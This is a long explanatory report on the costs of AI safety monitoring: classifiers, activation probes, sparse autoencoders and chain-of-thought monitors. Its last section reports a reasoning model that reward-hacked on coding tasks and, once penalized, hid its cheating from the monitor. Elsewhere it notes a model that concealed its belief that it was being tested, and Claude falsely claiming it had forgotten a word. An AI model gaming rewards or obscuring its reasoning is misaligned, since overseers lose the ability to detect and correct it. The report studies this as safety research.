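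Opus 4's list price was five times that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If it also cost five times as much to run, the old classifiers would have added only about 4.7% to its cost, even without any improvement. That is close to the 5% that Amodei gave for some of Anthropic's models, though he didn't say which. The fall from 4.7% to 1% is a reduction by a factor of about 4.7.

This doesn't agree with the paper, which reports that the relative cost fell 29-fold. Dividing 4.7% by 29 gives less than 0.2%. For a 29-fold saving to bring the cost down to 1%, the separate classifiers would have had to add nearly 29% to the cost of Opus 4, more than the estimate for the much cheaper Sonnet.

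At least one of the assumptions must be wrong. Opus 4 may cost far less than five times as much as Sonnet to run. The original 23.7% may have been too low, as the extra cost of the exchange classifier suggests. People may have used Opus 4 for different kinds of conversation. A simpler possibility is that someone at Anthropic took 3.5% of 23.7%, which is 0.8%, and rounded it up. The announcement does not show how the company calculated its figure.

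The 29-fold saving is the better guide to how much cheaper the safeguard became, because one team compared all the systems using the same unit. The 1% is the only published figure for what the safeguard costs now, but it is hypothetical. The shadow deployment was on Sonnet 4.5, whose list price was also a fifth of Opus 4's. If computing costs follow list prices and the conversations are similar, the overhead on Sonnet 4.5 would be about 5%.

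### Later in 2026

Anthropic does not appear to have published a newer figure for the running cost. In a February 2026 risk report, it wrote that it had changed its classifiers repeatedly, "both to improve robustness and reduce costs", and that it generally ran a bug bounty before deploying a significant change. This is good evidence that cost still influenced the design after May 2025, but Anthropic didn't say how much it had saved.

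Anthropic's later announcements are about false refusals. When Claude Fable 5 came out, its classifiers blocked almost all questions about biology and sent them to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months while researchers refined the classifiers. By August, the researchers had rewritten the rules and retrained the biology classifier, which reduced these diversions by about 85% in the company's tests. In the announcement, Anthropic weighs the inconvenience to users against delay and the risk of misuse, but does not discuss computing.

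In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported that the cybersecurity safeguards in the company's coding tool made about 60% fewer interventions, partly because the new model was allowed to look for software vulnerabilities. It gave no computing cost for the classifiers either. It announced a price cut for text that the model has already processed and stored, which lowered the typical customer's bill by about 25%. By the list-price method, a classifier whose cost stayed the same would now have an overhead one third higher.

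Researchers outside Anthropic have found other computation to reuse. Many language models come with a small module that predicts the next few tokens, so that the main model can check several at once and answer faster. In *Speculative Probing*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) turned this module into a classifier by adding a short learned prompt to the end of the text. On harmful prompts in several languages, the classifier matched or beat specialized safety classifiers with 8 billion parameters. They describe the overhead as negligible for a system that already uses such a module, because the information the classifier needs is already in the processor's memory.

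## Are activation probes really almost free?

Activation probes add almost no arithmetic. A probe adds well under a million operations to the tens of billions that a mid-sized language model performs for each token. On working servers, researchers in 2026 measured throughput losses between 0.6% and about 7%, depending on where the probe ran and how many layers' activations the server had to hold. Running a second language model would still take far more compute. But operation counts leave out the work of building the probe into the serving software, retraining it for each new model and dealing with its mistakes.

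### What a linear probe computes

The simplest type is a linear probe, which has one learned weight for each activation it reads, plus a constant. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, define its score as

score = constant + (weight 1 × activation 1) + (weight 2 × activation 2) + …

with one term for every activation. A standard function converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1, and the safeguard steps in if the probability passes a threshold. To monitor an answer while the model writes it, the safeguard repeats the sum for each new token. Anthropic's version also smooths the scores with a moving average, which means remembering just one number between tokens.

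A probe does one multiplication and one addition for each activation it reads. A probe that reads every layer therefore needs 2 × layers × width operations per token, where the width is the number of activations in a layer. Cunningham and colleagues calculated their figure of 377,000 operations from 46 layers and a width of 4,096. Their figure for a small classifier is 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many, based on two operations per parameter.

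### Checking the count

Cunningham and colleagues give these as the dimensions of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, but both numbers are wrong. The released model has 62 layers and a width of 5,376. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 1,416 million parameters in the table that turns tokens into activations and 262,000 entries in the vocabulary. Dividing the parameters by the entries gives a width of about 5,400.

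The 46 layers match Gemma 2 27B, the previous generation, but that model's width is 4,608, according to *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026). The specification site ApX gives the same wrong pair of numbers for Gemma 3 27B, though there is no evidence that the researchers took them from there.

With the right dimensions, the probe needs about 667,000 operations per token, or 77% more. The classifier's figure is also a little high, because the rule of two operations per parameter usually leaves out the token table, and a text classifier doesn't need the part of the model that processes images. Without these parts, the smaller Gemma model has about 3.2 billion parameters and needs 6.4 billion operations per token. These corrections don't change the conclusion, because the classifier still does nearly 10,000 times as much arithmetic as the probe, and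 the probe adds only about 0.001% to the guarded model's own 54 billion operations.

### The Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues studied probes because they considered language-model monitors too expensive to run on every request. They trained probes to detect when users asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks, and compared them with Gemini models prompted to do the same job. The main measure was a weighted error rate in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, and a false alarm on a harmless security question counts less than either.

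| Classifier | Weighted error | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 2.38% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Probe the researchers selected | 2.64% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Ordinary attention probe | 3.53% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 11.37% | 55.41% | 0.2% |
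| Linear probe, average score | 6.18% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 8.63% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |

The researchers say their best probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as the language models. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro both have lower weighted errors than any probe, so the results don't support the researchers' statement at one point that the probes perform better. Elsewhere they call the performance "comparable", which is fairer, especially since the uncertainties are wide. The selected probe does beat Flash Lite, the smallest of the three language models.

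The selected probe and Flash had similar totals, but the probe missed 42% of the harmful requests that a language model had disguised as stories, while Flash missed 21%.

Long prompts were the main problem for older probe designs. The test prompts contained up to about a million tokens of code, with the harmful request before, after or among the files. Averaging the scores over the whole prompt worked badly, as it had in Anthropic's earlier tests. Taking the highest moving average finds the request, but a million tokens also create many chances for a false alarm.

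Training on long prompts fixed this but cost 22 times as much. The training data did not fit in the accelerators' memory, so the researchers had to build a system to swap it in and out. In a model as wide as Gemma 3 27B, one layer's activations for a million-token prompt take up about 11 gigabytes at two bytes per value, and those of all 62 layers take up nearly 670 gigabytes.

The selected probe's design makes most of this 22-fold expense unnecessary. The probe takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result, so prompt length matters much less. It was trained only on short prompts, but its error is close to that of the probe trained on long ones.

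Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade in which a probe decides the clear cases and passes prompts that score between two thresholds to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone. Its estimated cost is about one-fiftieth of Flash's, but that figure probably doesn't describe the most accurate version. The paper gives two different figures for the share of prompts that version passes to Flash, 8% and about 3%. If every prompt cost the same to check, those shares would mean about one-twelfth and one-thirty-third of the cost of Flash.

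### Does an attention probe have to start again at every token?

An attention probe averages the scores of a text's tokens, giving some more weight than others. It needs less computation than its resemblance to attention inside a language model suggests. In the model, each new token is compared with all the earlier ones, so the total work grows with the square of the text's length. In a probe, each new token also changes the relative weight of every earlier token, since the weights have to add up to 100%, but the probe doesn't have to recalculate everything each time.

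Kramár and colleagues show that this is false. The probe makes the same comparison for every token, using a fixed set of learned numbers, so a token's raw weight never changes once the probe has computed it. Only the total changes. The probe can therefore keep two running sums:

weighted sum = old weighted sum + (new weight × new value)

total weight = old total weight + new weight

The probe's score is the weighted sum of the token values divided by their total weight. Suppose the tokens so far have a weighted sum of 6 and a total weight of 4, for a score of 1.5. A new token with weight 4 and value 3 adds 12 to the weighted sum and 4 to the total weight, so the score rises to 18/8, or 2.25. The probe can make this update without reprocessing any earlier token.

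The computation now grows in proportion to the length of the text, and memory use stays constant. A probe with ten attention heads (ten such averages running side by side) stores 20 numbers, however long the conversation is. This method doesn't work for probes that stack several layers of attention.

Kramár and colleagues say "one might naively think" this but attribute the mistake to nobody, so there is no sign that it ever deterred a developer. But a related belief persists. Seven months later, Zhang and colleagues grouped MultiMax, another probe from the Gemini study, with separate classifier models as "very costly" because it processes every token's activations. Their version has 412,000 parameters, so it needs about 824,000 operations per token, roughly 0.005% of the operations performed by the 9-billion-parameter model it monitors. MultiMax uses the highest score from each head, and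 a running maximum is even easier to update than an average. It uses substantial resources only if the system stores all the activations and processes them at the end.

Speculative probing, the paper's own method, takes less computation than MultiMax for a single check of a long text. It borrows a prediction module from the guarded model, and each step of that module starts by multiplying by a matrix of about 34 million weights. That multiplication alone takes as much arithmetic as running MultiMax over about 80 tokens, so speculative probing would take much more computation than MultiMax if it checked every token. On a test of whether a user's request contradicts the developer's instructions, speculative probing reached at most 92.0% accuracy on the largest model, compared with 93.5% for MultiMax and 81.7% for a simple probe that reads only the last token.

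### What happens on a real server

Serving software is designed to process many users' requests at once, as fast as possible. To use a probe, that software has to output activations it would otherwise discard, and if the probe is meant to block harmful text, the user has to wait for its result. Alfano and colleagues name integration with serving software as one of three obstacles to wider use of probes. They built their own integrations for two popular serving programs, vLLM and SGLang.

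*GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026) tests how many probes a server can run at once. Its probes combine a few yes-or-no signals with simple logic, such as "the first or the second, but not the third". The signals come from sparse autoencoders, networks that translate activations into features people can often name. A full autoencoder uses a lot of memory, so the system computes only the features its probes use, an average of 3.8 per probe.

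*Undercurrent* (2026) describes another system for running probes. So far it has been tested only with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor.

| Measured by | Guarded model | What the server ran | Loss of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfano and colleagues | Beam, 501 billion parameters | One probe, on one of the model's four graphics processors | 4.8% |
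| Alfano and colleagues | Beam, 501 billion parameters | The same probe, on a fifth graphics processor | 0.6% |
| Spanioli and David | Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 1,000 logic-based probes | 2–3% |
| Spanioli and David | Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | Storage for the activations of all 42 layers, without any probe | 7.2% |
| *Undercurrent* | GPT-2 | Ordinary probes | Too small to detect |
| *Undercurrent* | GPT-2 | A deliberately slow probe that the model had to wait for | 53% |

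Spanioli and David's measurements suggest that moving and storing activations uses more resources than the probe's arithmetic. Holding every layer's activations slowed the server more than running a thousand probes that process each layer as it finishes. It also took 6.2% of the memory the server uses to track conversations in progress, compared with 0.2% for the thousand probes. That memory limits how many users the server can serve.

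The *Undercurrent* tests are weak evidence that ordinary probes are free, because the model's speed varied by about 5% between runs even without a probe. That variation would hide a slowdown as large as the one Alfano and colleagues found. The slow probe is more informative. It took 100 milliseconds per token, about twice as long as the model, and output fell by more than half when the model had to wait for it. A server can avoid the wait by skipping activations when the probe falls behind, but this leaves some tokens unchecked.

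Loss of output also does not measure delay. When Alfano and colleagues' probe shared a processor with the model, delay grew much more than output fell.

### New models and missing activations

A probe's weights fit the activations of one model, so a developer has to train a new probe for each successor. But a classifier that reads text can guard more than one model, as when Anthropic used classifiers built from Claude Haiku 3.5 to guard both Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.

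The labelled examples can be reused for a new model, and they are probably the expensive part. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe on more than a million labelled pieces of conversation, and labelling each piece took several calls to a language model. Some of the conversations came from other models. The researchers ran the recorded text through Beam to get its activations, and they would have to do the same for Beam's successor. Kramár and colleagues needed only 3,175 training examples, but they trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the best result.

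A probe also loses its cost advantage if the guarded model's activations are unavailable, because a model then has to process the text again. Activations can be unavailable when a company uses a model through another company's service, or checks old conversations whose activations nobody saved.

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared probes and text monitors for monitoring a model with 32 billion parameters. The probes used much less compute because they reused activations the model had already produced. Recomputing those activations would take up to 64 billion operations per token, compared with about 14 billion and 8 billion for the two text monitors, which have 7 billion and 4 billion parameters. The probes read only layer 48, so the recomputation could stop there, but it would still take several times as much compute as either text monitor.

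### Accuracy is part of the cost

Guan and colleagues trained their probes and the larger text monitor on the same labelled answers. Given a random harmful answer and a random safe one, the text monitors scored the harmful one higher more than 99% of the time, and the probes did so 96.5% to 98.2% of the time. This gap matters more when someone has to set a threshold for flagging answers. With thresholds set for a target of 1% false alarms, the best probe on that measure caught 89.6% of harmful answers but flagged 3.9% of safe ones, while the larger text monitor caught 92.8% and flagged 0.2%.

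The probes did better when the monitors had to judge answers as the model wrote them. A probe that averaged its scores over recent tokens caught 91.3% of harmful answers and flagged 1.7% of safe ones. The larger text monitor caught only 57.5% and flagged 16.3%. The smaller text monitor, designed for this job, caught 94.8% and flagged 5.8%.

With enough training data, a probe may outperform a text monitor. Alfano and colleagues built a probe that detected 93.1% of harmful passages, while a text monitor using the language model Kimi K3 detected 72.7%. The comparison may favor the probe, because the probe was trained on examples labelled under the same policy as the test. Spanioli and David's logic-based probes averaged 80.5% accuracy over 24 varied tasks, about one percentage point below probes that use the full autoencoder. That accuracy is too low for blocking requests without a second check.

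In a cascade, a probe's false positives also use compute. Suppose a probe on Gemma 3 27B wrongly sends 3.9% of harmless traffic to a classifier that needs 8 billion operations per token. This adds an average of 312 million operations per harmless token, nearly 470 times what the probe itself needs.

A developer can therefore justify using a much more elaborate probe if it makes fewer mistakes. Oldfield and colleagues add terms that multiply activations together, and compute them only when the linear probe's score is uncertain. On some models and types of harmful request, the extra terms raised accuracy by up to 10%. For one layer of Gemma 3 27B, multiplying every activation by every other would take about 58 million operations per token, but they use a compressed version that needs far fewer. Even the uncompressed version would save enough computation to offset its own if it cut those false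 alarms by a fifth.

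## Was interpretability held back by its cost or by its results?

Interpretability was held back mainly by its results, at least at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which have both explained their decisions publicly. Both companies invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activity into many features that can be read separately. Google DeepMind cut back its research on them in 2025 after simple probes did better at a practical task. Anthropic has since turned toward tools that translate activity into text, and at least one of these probably needs far more computation per use than a sparse autoencoder.

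### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single activation in a language model rarely has a clear meaning. The usual explanation is that the model represents more concepts than a layer has activations, so each concept is a combination of many activations, and the combinations overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to separate these concepts. Its encoder converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, called features, nearly all of which are zero. Its decoder approximately rebuilds the activations from the few that are not zero.

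Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained their autoencoders to minimize

squared reconstruction error + penalty × number of active features

The first term keeps the features faithful to the activations, and the second keeps the list of active features short enough to read. Training doesn't specify which concepts to find, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature means.

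*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. It found features for flattery, the Golden Gate Bridge and security flaws in code. When the researchers held the flattery feature at five times its normal maximum, the model congratulated a user on inventing the saying "stop and smell the roses".

### The cost of training

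Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, all on the model's middle layer. The computing required grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. Computing requirements influenced one detail of the design. The researchers chose the set of activations in that layer partly because it was smaller and so took less computing to process.

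About 65% of the largest autoencoder's features were dead, meaning they never became active on a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 35% for the middle one and 2% for the smallest. The largest had eight times as many features as the middle one but only about 4.3 times as many that became active. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes changes to the training that left few dead features even in an autoencoder with 16 million features, trained on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens.

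The strongest statement about cost is in the limitations section of *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The researchers thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, and that finding them all, in all layers, would take "much more compute than the total compute needed to train the underlying models", which they called untenable. This was a guess, since they had no estimate of how many features the model contains. It also applies only to finding every feature, a condition that people could easily leave out when repeating the claim.

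Google DeepMind has published compute figures for Gemma Scope, a large but incomplete set of autoencoders. It covers every layer of two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and three layers of the 27B version. It contains more than 400 autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting versions with different numbers of active features, and more than 30 million features in total. Lieberum and colleagues put the compute used at over 20% of GPT-3's training compute. Google DeepMind (2024) put it at about 15% of Gemma 2 9B's training compute in its announcement.

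These figures agree because both shares come to roughly 6.5 × 10²² operations. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each training token, training took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3 and about 4.3 × 10²³ for Gemma 2 9B. The comparison with GPT-3 sounds more alarming only because GPT-3 is much larger and more famous, though it was trained on far less text.

One autoencoder is much cheaper to train than a full suite. Using eight of Google's older TPU chips, Lieberum and colleagues could process a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds for an autoencoder with 131,000 features. At that speed, training on 8 billion tokens takes about 24 hours. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a smaller academic experiment in which training one on a language model took about as long on a single graphics processor. A university group can afford to train one autoencoder,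 but not 2,000. Lieberum and colleagues wrote that the cost of comprehensive suites had limited research outside industry, and they released their own suite to help with this.

Storing the roughly 20 pebibytes of activations that Gemma Scope required was cheaper than regenerating them. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than generating them again. Running Gemma 2 9B over 8 billion tokens takes about three times as much arithmetic as training one 131,000-feature autoencoder on the resulting activations, so regenerating them for every autoencoder would roughly quadruple the computing.

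### The cost of explaining features

Nobody can label millions of features by hand. In 2023, OpenAI tried to automate a similar job for neurons, the individual units inside a network. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes how GPT-4 wrote and scored explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. In the scoring method, called simulation, GPT-4 used an explanation to predict how active the neuron would be on each token, and the researchers compared the predictions with the real activity.

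OpenAI described the procedure as "quite compute intensive" but gave no figure there. The results were also disappointing. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and only about 0.3% of neurons had one that scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

In July 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that explaining 1.5 million features from autoencoders trained on GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, an open model, or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed one. It estimated that earlier methods would cost about $200,000.

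Most of the saving comes from easier scoring tests. In "detection", a model reads the explanation and picks out the passages that should activate the feature. In "fuzzing", it judges whether the right words are marked in each passage. Neither test requires a prediction for every token. The group's later paper, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024), gives prices for much more thorough scoring. The table converts both sets of estimates to dollars per million features. The rows with 100 examples come from the paper and use a 70-billion-parameter Llama as the cheaper model, while the others come from the 2024 post and use GPT-4o mini.

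| Step | Examples scored per feature | Cheaper model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the explanation | None | $160 | $3,400 |
| Detection or fuzzing | 5 | $125 | $2,540 |
| Simulation | 5 | $4,700 | $96,000 |
| Detection | 100 | $5,880 | $55,000 |
| Fuzzing | 100 | $6,760 | $62,000 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 100 | $36,000 | $315,000 |
| Simulation, token by token | 100 | $187,000 | $2.2 million |

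The $8,500 estimate seems to include only the light scoring. Writing 1.5 million explanations with Claude and scoring each on five examples would cost about $8,900 at these prices. Scoring each on 100 examples by detection would raise the total to nearly $90,000.

Paulo and colleagues also state that writing explanations with Llama would cost $200 per million features, which looks too low. Their scoring prices imply a rate of about $0.34 per million tokens. They show the model 40 examples of 32 tokens for each feature, and at that rate the examples alone would cost about $435 per million features. But both figures are small compared with the cost of thorough scoring.

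The cheaper model's explanations are only slightly worse. EleutherAI initially found that open models were somewhat worse than Claude at explaining features. Paulo and colleagues later found that Claude's explanations did not score much higher than Llama's, and that both were similar to a person's.

At these prices, writing explanations for Gemma Scope's 30 million features with Llama would cost on the order of $10,000, and scoring them by detection about $176,000. Using Claude for token-by-token simulation would cost about $66 million. The scoring method therefore affects the cost much more than the number of features does. Templeton and colleagues point out that a particular application doesn't require explaining every feature, because one or a few well-chosen prompts are usually enough to find the relevant ones.

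### The comparison with probes

Cost had not deterred Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In an early progress update, the team listed scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models as one of its two main goals. It changed direction after testing whether the autoencoders were useful outside interpretability research.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose the task of detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, disguised with unfamiliar jailbreaks. Some harmless prompts also contained harmful text, for example by asking the model to repeat it in capital letters. The researchers expected autoencoders to do well here because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

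An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single feature could not fit the training data. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction than on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded some of the information the probe needed.

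The autoencoders did help the researchers notice that the harmful and harmless training prompts were formatted differently. They fixed this before the comparison, which may have helped the probes. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could identify such faults about as well. Two of that paper's five authors also worked on the DeepMind study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

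Smith and colleagues wrote that the probe result alone would not have changed their plans. But other groups had found that autoencoders did badly at removing knowledge from models and steering their behavior. Smith and colleagues argued that if the method were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where it beats simple alternatives. They cut back because of the method's performance, although they also mentioned the "major up front cost" of training and suggested looking for ways to reduce it.

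The team's next steps support this account. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, which covers five Gemma 3 models and required about 110 petabytes of storage, roughly five times as much as the original. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) still describes full suites as resource-intensive compared with probes. The team also trained autoencoders that span several layers. The computation these require normally grows with the square of the number of layers, but software that skips inactive features made it grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers. Some of this work may have been under way before the team changed its priorities, but a team that lacked the resources for autoencoders would hardly have trained a larger set of them.

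The same month, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted more broadly, from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to problems where it could measure practical progress.

### Tools that translate activity into text

Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Full understanding has proved difficult, and the team now favors work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey gives several reasons, including that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down and that investigators need to explain cases where Claude misbehaved.

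Lindsey reports more success with tools that translate a model's activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on some of these tools in production, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such tool, the natural language autoencoder, in May. It replaces the list of features with ordinary sentences. One language model describes an activation vector (the list of activations for one token) in words, and another tries to reconstruct the vector from the description. Both start as copies of the model under study, and the researchers train them together to make the reconstruction accurate. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being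 tested but didn't say so.

Published running costs for these tools are hard to find, but they can be estimated roughly from the design. If the first model writes a 100-token description, this takes about as much computing as having the model it describes write 100 tokens, because the two models are the same size. Describing the activity at every token would therefore add about 10,000% to the computing needed to run the guarded model, while describing it at one token in a thousand would add about 10%.

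For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the encoder of a sparse autoencoder with 131,000 features needs about 0.94 billion operations per token, or 5% of what the model itself uses. The 100-token description would take about 2,000 times as many operations as the encoder. It would be strange to turn to such descriptions if compute had been the main problem with sparse autoencoders.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe an improved "Jacobian lens" in the October issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026). This translation tool reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. It uses a single linear map for each layer, so running it should take much less computing than having a second language model write descriptions.

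### Would more computing have fixed the results?

Cost could also explain the poor results. If autoencoders find only a small fraction of a model's features, they may be missing the ones needed to recognize harmful requests. Paulo and colleagues found that autoencoders with more features had more interpretable ones.

Size may not have been the main problem. The extra training on chat data closed half the gap with probes without enlarging the autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the method on artificial data whose true features they knew, and it recovered only 9% of them. Templeton and colleagues had also listed problems that more computing would not solve. For example, their training method systematically underestimated how active features were, and they had no direct measure of a feature set's quality.

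A better reply from supporters of fuller explanation is that the comparison with probes tests the wrong ability. A researcher has to choose a concept before training a probe for it, while an autoencoder can reveal concepts that nobody thought of. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word, it replied that it had, although it cannot do this. They noticed that a feature for internal conflict was active just before the answer. When they strengthened the feature, Claude gave the word and replied that it couldn't forget. They doubted that they would have predicted this feature. Smith and colleagues also accept that harmful intent may not be a single concept inside the model, in which case the autoencoder could be working as intended.

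The amount of data also matters. When Templeton and colleagues built simple probes from only the few examples they had used to find their features, they could not interpret the probes and mostly failed to steer the model with them. The DeepMind study trained its probes on thousands of labelled examples. Autoencoders may therefore be worth their initial cost when researchers have many questions but few labelled examples.

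Critics of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not want everyone to stop working on them. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says that a future form of the method might prove useful and that pursuing a more ambitious version is reasonable. Smith and colleagues said it was extremely hard to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones. Research has continued. In the June 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson describe SAEs as "a valuable tool". *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) evaluates newer sets of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen models.

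### Which outcome?

Nobody has tested the belief that finding a complete set of features would cost more than training the model. Gemma Scope cost much less than training Gemma 2 9B, but this doesn't contradict it, because nobody thinks Gemma Scope is complete. To test the belief, researchers would need a way to know when they had found all the features.

The estimated cost of automated explanations fell, mostly because researchers redesigned the scoring. EleutherAI compared the old and new methods using estimates based on list prices, which are weaker evidence than measured costs.

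Neither belief seems to have determined what the two companies did. Cost probably had more influence on researchers elsewhere, who could train a single autoencoder but had to wait for Google DeepMind to release a full suite of them.

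## What does it cost to monitor a model's written reasoning?

In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that its monitors used roughly 20% as much computing as the inference they were monitoring. That estimate leaves out the "monitorability tax", which is what a developer gives up to keep the reasoning readable. OpenAI's researchers have used that term for two choices, one about how to train a model and one about which model to deploy.

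### Leaving the reasoning out of the reward

Companies train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a high reward. Models sometimes learn to earn the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for reward hacking in a more capable OpenAI model as it trained on coding tasks (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, March 2025).

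Two kinds of cheating had spread to nearly all the tasks. A monitor given the model's reasoning as well as its actions caught 95% of these cases, while a monitor given only the actions and final outputs caught 60%. The first monitor didn't catch more just by flagging more of everything, since about 77% of its flags matched one of the two known cheats, compared with 81% for the other monitor. Some of the remaining flags may also have been correct, because both monitors checked for any kind of misbehavior.

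A monitor this good could also be used in training, by penalizing the model whenever the monitor flags its reasoning. Baker and colleagues tried this on a less advanced model. The penalized model solved more tasks honestly and cheated less than a model trained without the penalty. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor now caught almost none of that cheating. The researchers concluded that it may be safer not to train on the reasoning at all, even though this means giving up a real improvement, a loss that is the first meaning of the term "monitorability tax".

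The paper's main text doesn't express the loss as a percentage. Its introduction mentions "slightly less performant models", which is closer to an expectation than a measurement. A single percentage also wouldn't show how the effect changed during training. Early on, the penalty made the model more capable without making it cheat more, and problems appeared later. A developer who knew when to stop could perhaps keep the gain in capability and still have an informative monitor. Baker and colleagues could see the change only because they built tasks in which a program could detect the cheating, and most real tasks have no such check.

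They also used the monitor after training to reject suspicious solutions and make the model try again, up to 32 times. This avoids training on the reasoning but uses more computation. By Leike's measure, a model that always needed 32 attempts would have a performance tax of 3,100%. Midway through training, the model without the penalty often failed to get even one of its 32 solutions past the monitor, so recovering the lost performance by retrying would have taken a lot of computation.

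### A smaller model that thinks for longer

The second meaning comes from OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025), which measures how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning. It uses 13 evaluations with a total of 24 test environments. Some evaluations change one thing about a task, such as adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell why the model's behavior changed. Others use problems with only a few valid solutions and check whether the monitor can tell which one the model used. In the rest, the monitor has to predict a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated.

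The score, g-mean², is usually defined as the share of positive cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases that it doesn't flag. A monitor that gets 90% of each right scores 0.81, and a monitor that flags everything scores zero. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets and the code for the score (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*), so outside researchers can repeat much of the work.

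OpenAI trained a family of models that varied by a factor of about 100 in the compute used for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The researchers then trained each model with reinforcement learning on the same math, science and coding tasks. They ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared how easy the models were to monitor at settings where they were equally capable. A small model that reasoned for longer could match the capability of a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor.

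OpenAI's announcement first describes the monitorability tax as the extra inference compute this swap requires, and later as a small loss of capability. The two descriptions are consistent if the developer starts with a large model at low effort. Replacing it with a small model at high effort gives about the same capability for more compute. Letting the large model use that extra compute to think for longer would have made it slightly more capable. The tax is therefore extra compute at fixed capability, or lost capability at fixed compute. Baker and colleagues had already included "more expensive inference" in their description of the tax, so the two meanings overlapped from the start.

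The announcement's graph marks multiples of inference compute, but the text doesn't include their sizes or how the researchers estimated them. A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters might answer in 1,000 tokens, while a smaller one with 10 billion parameters needs 15,000 tokens to do equally well. At two operations per parameter per token, the large model uses about 200 trillion operations and the small one about 300 trillion, or 50% more.

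The user might object more to the wait than to the 50%. If the small model writes each token three times as fast, its answer still takes five times as long. OpenAI mentions that waiting time could affect the choice but left it out of the analysis. The researchers also trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was noticeably off the trend, so the trade-off might look different if they repeated the experiment. They measured capability on the same kinds of tasks the models had trained on, so it is unclear how the smaller models would compare on unfamiliar work.

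Asking a model follow-up questions may be a cheaper way to get more reasoning to read. OpenAI's researchers let models answer, then asked them questions such as whether they had used a hint, and gave the monitor the new reasoning. This helped most when the model had reasoned only briefly before answering. A developer could ask follow-up questions only in suspicious cases, whereas a smaller, slower model costs more on every request. The results are preliminary, and the researchers tried only a few kinds of question.

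### Is the reasoning cheap to check because it is already written?

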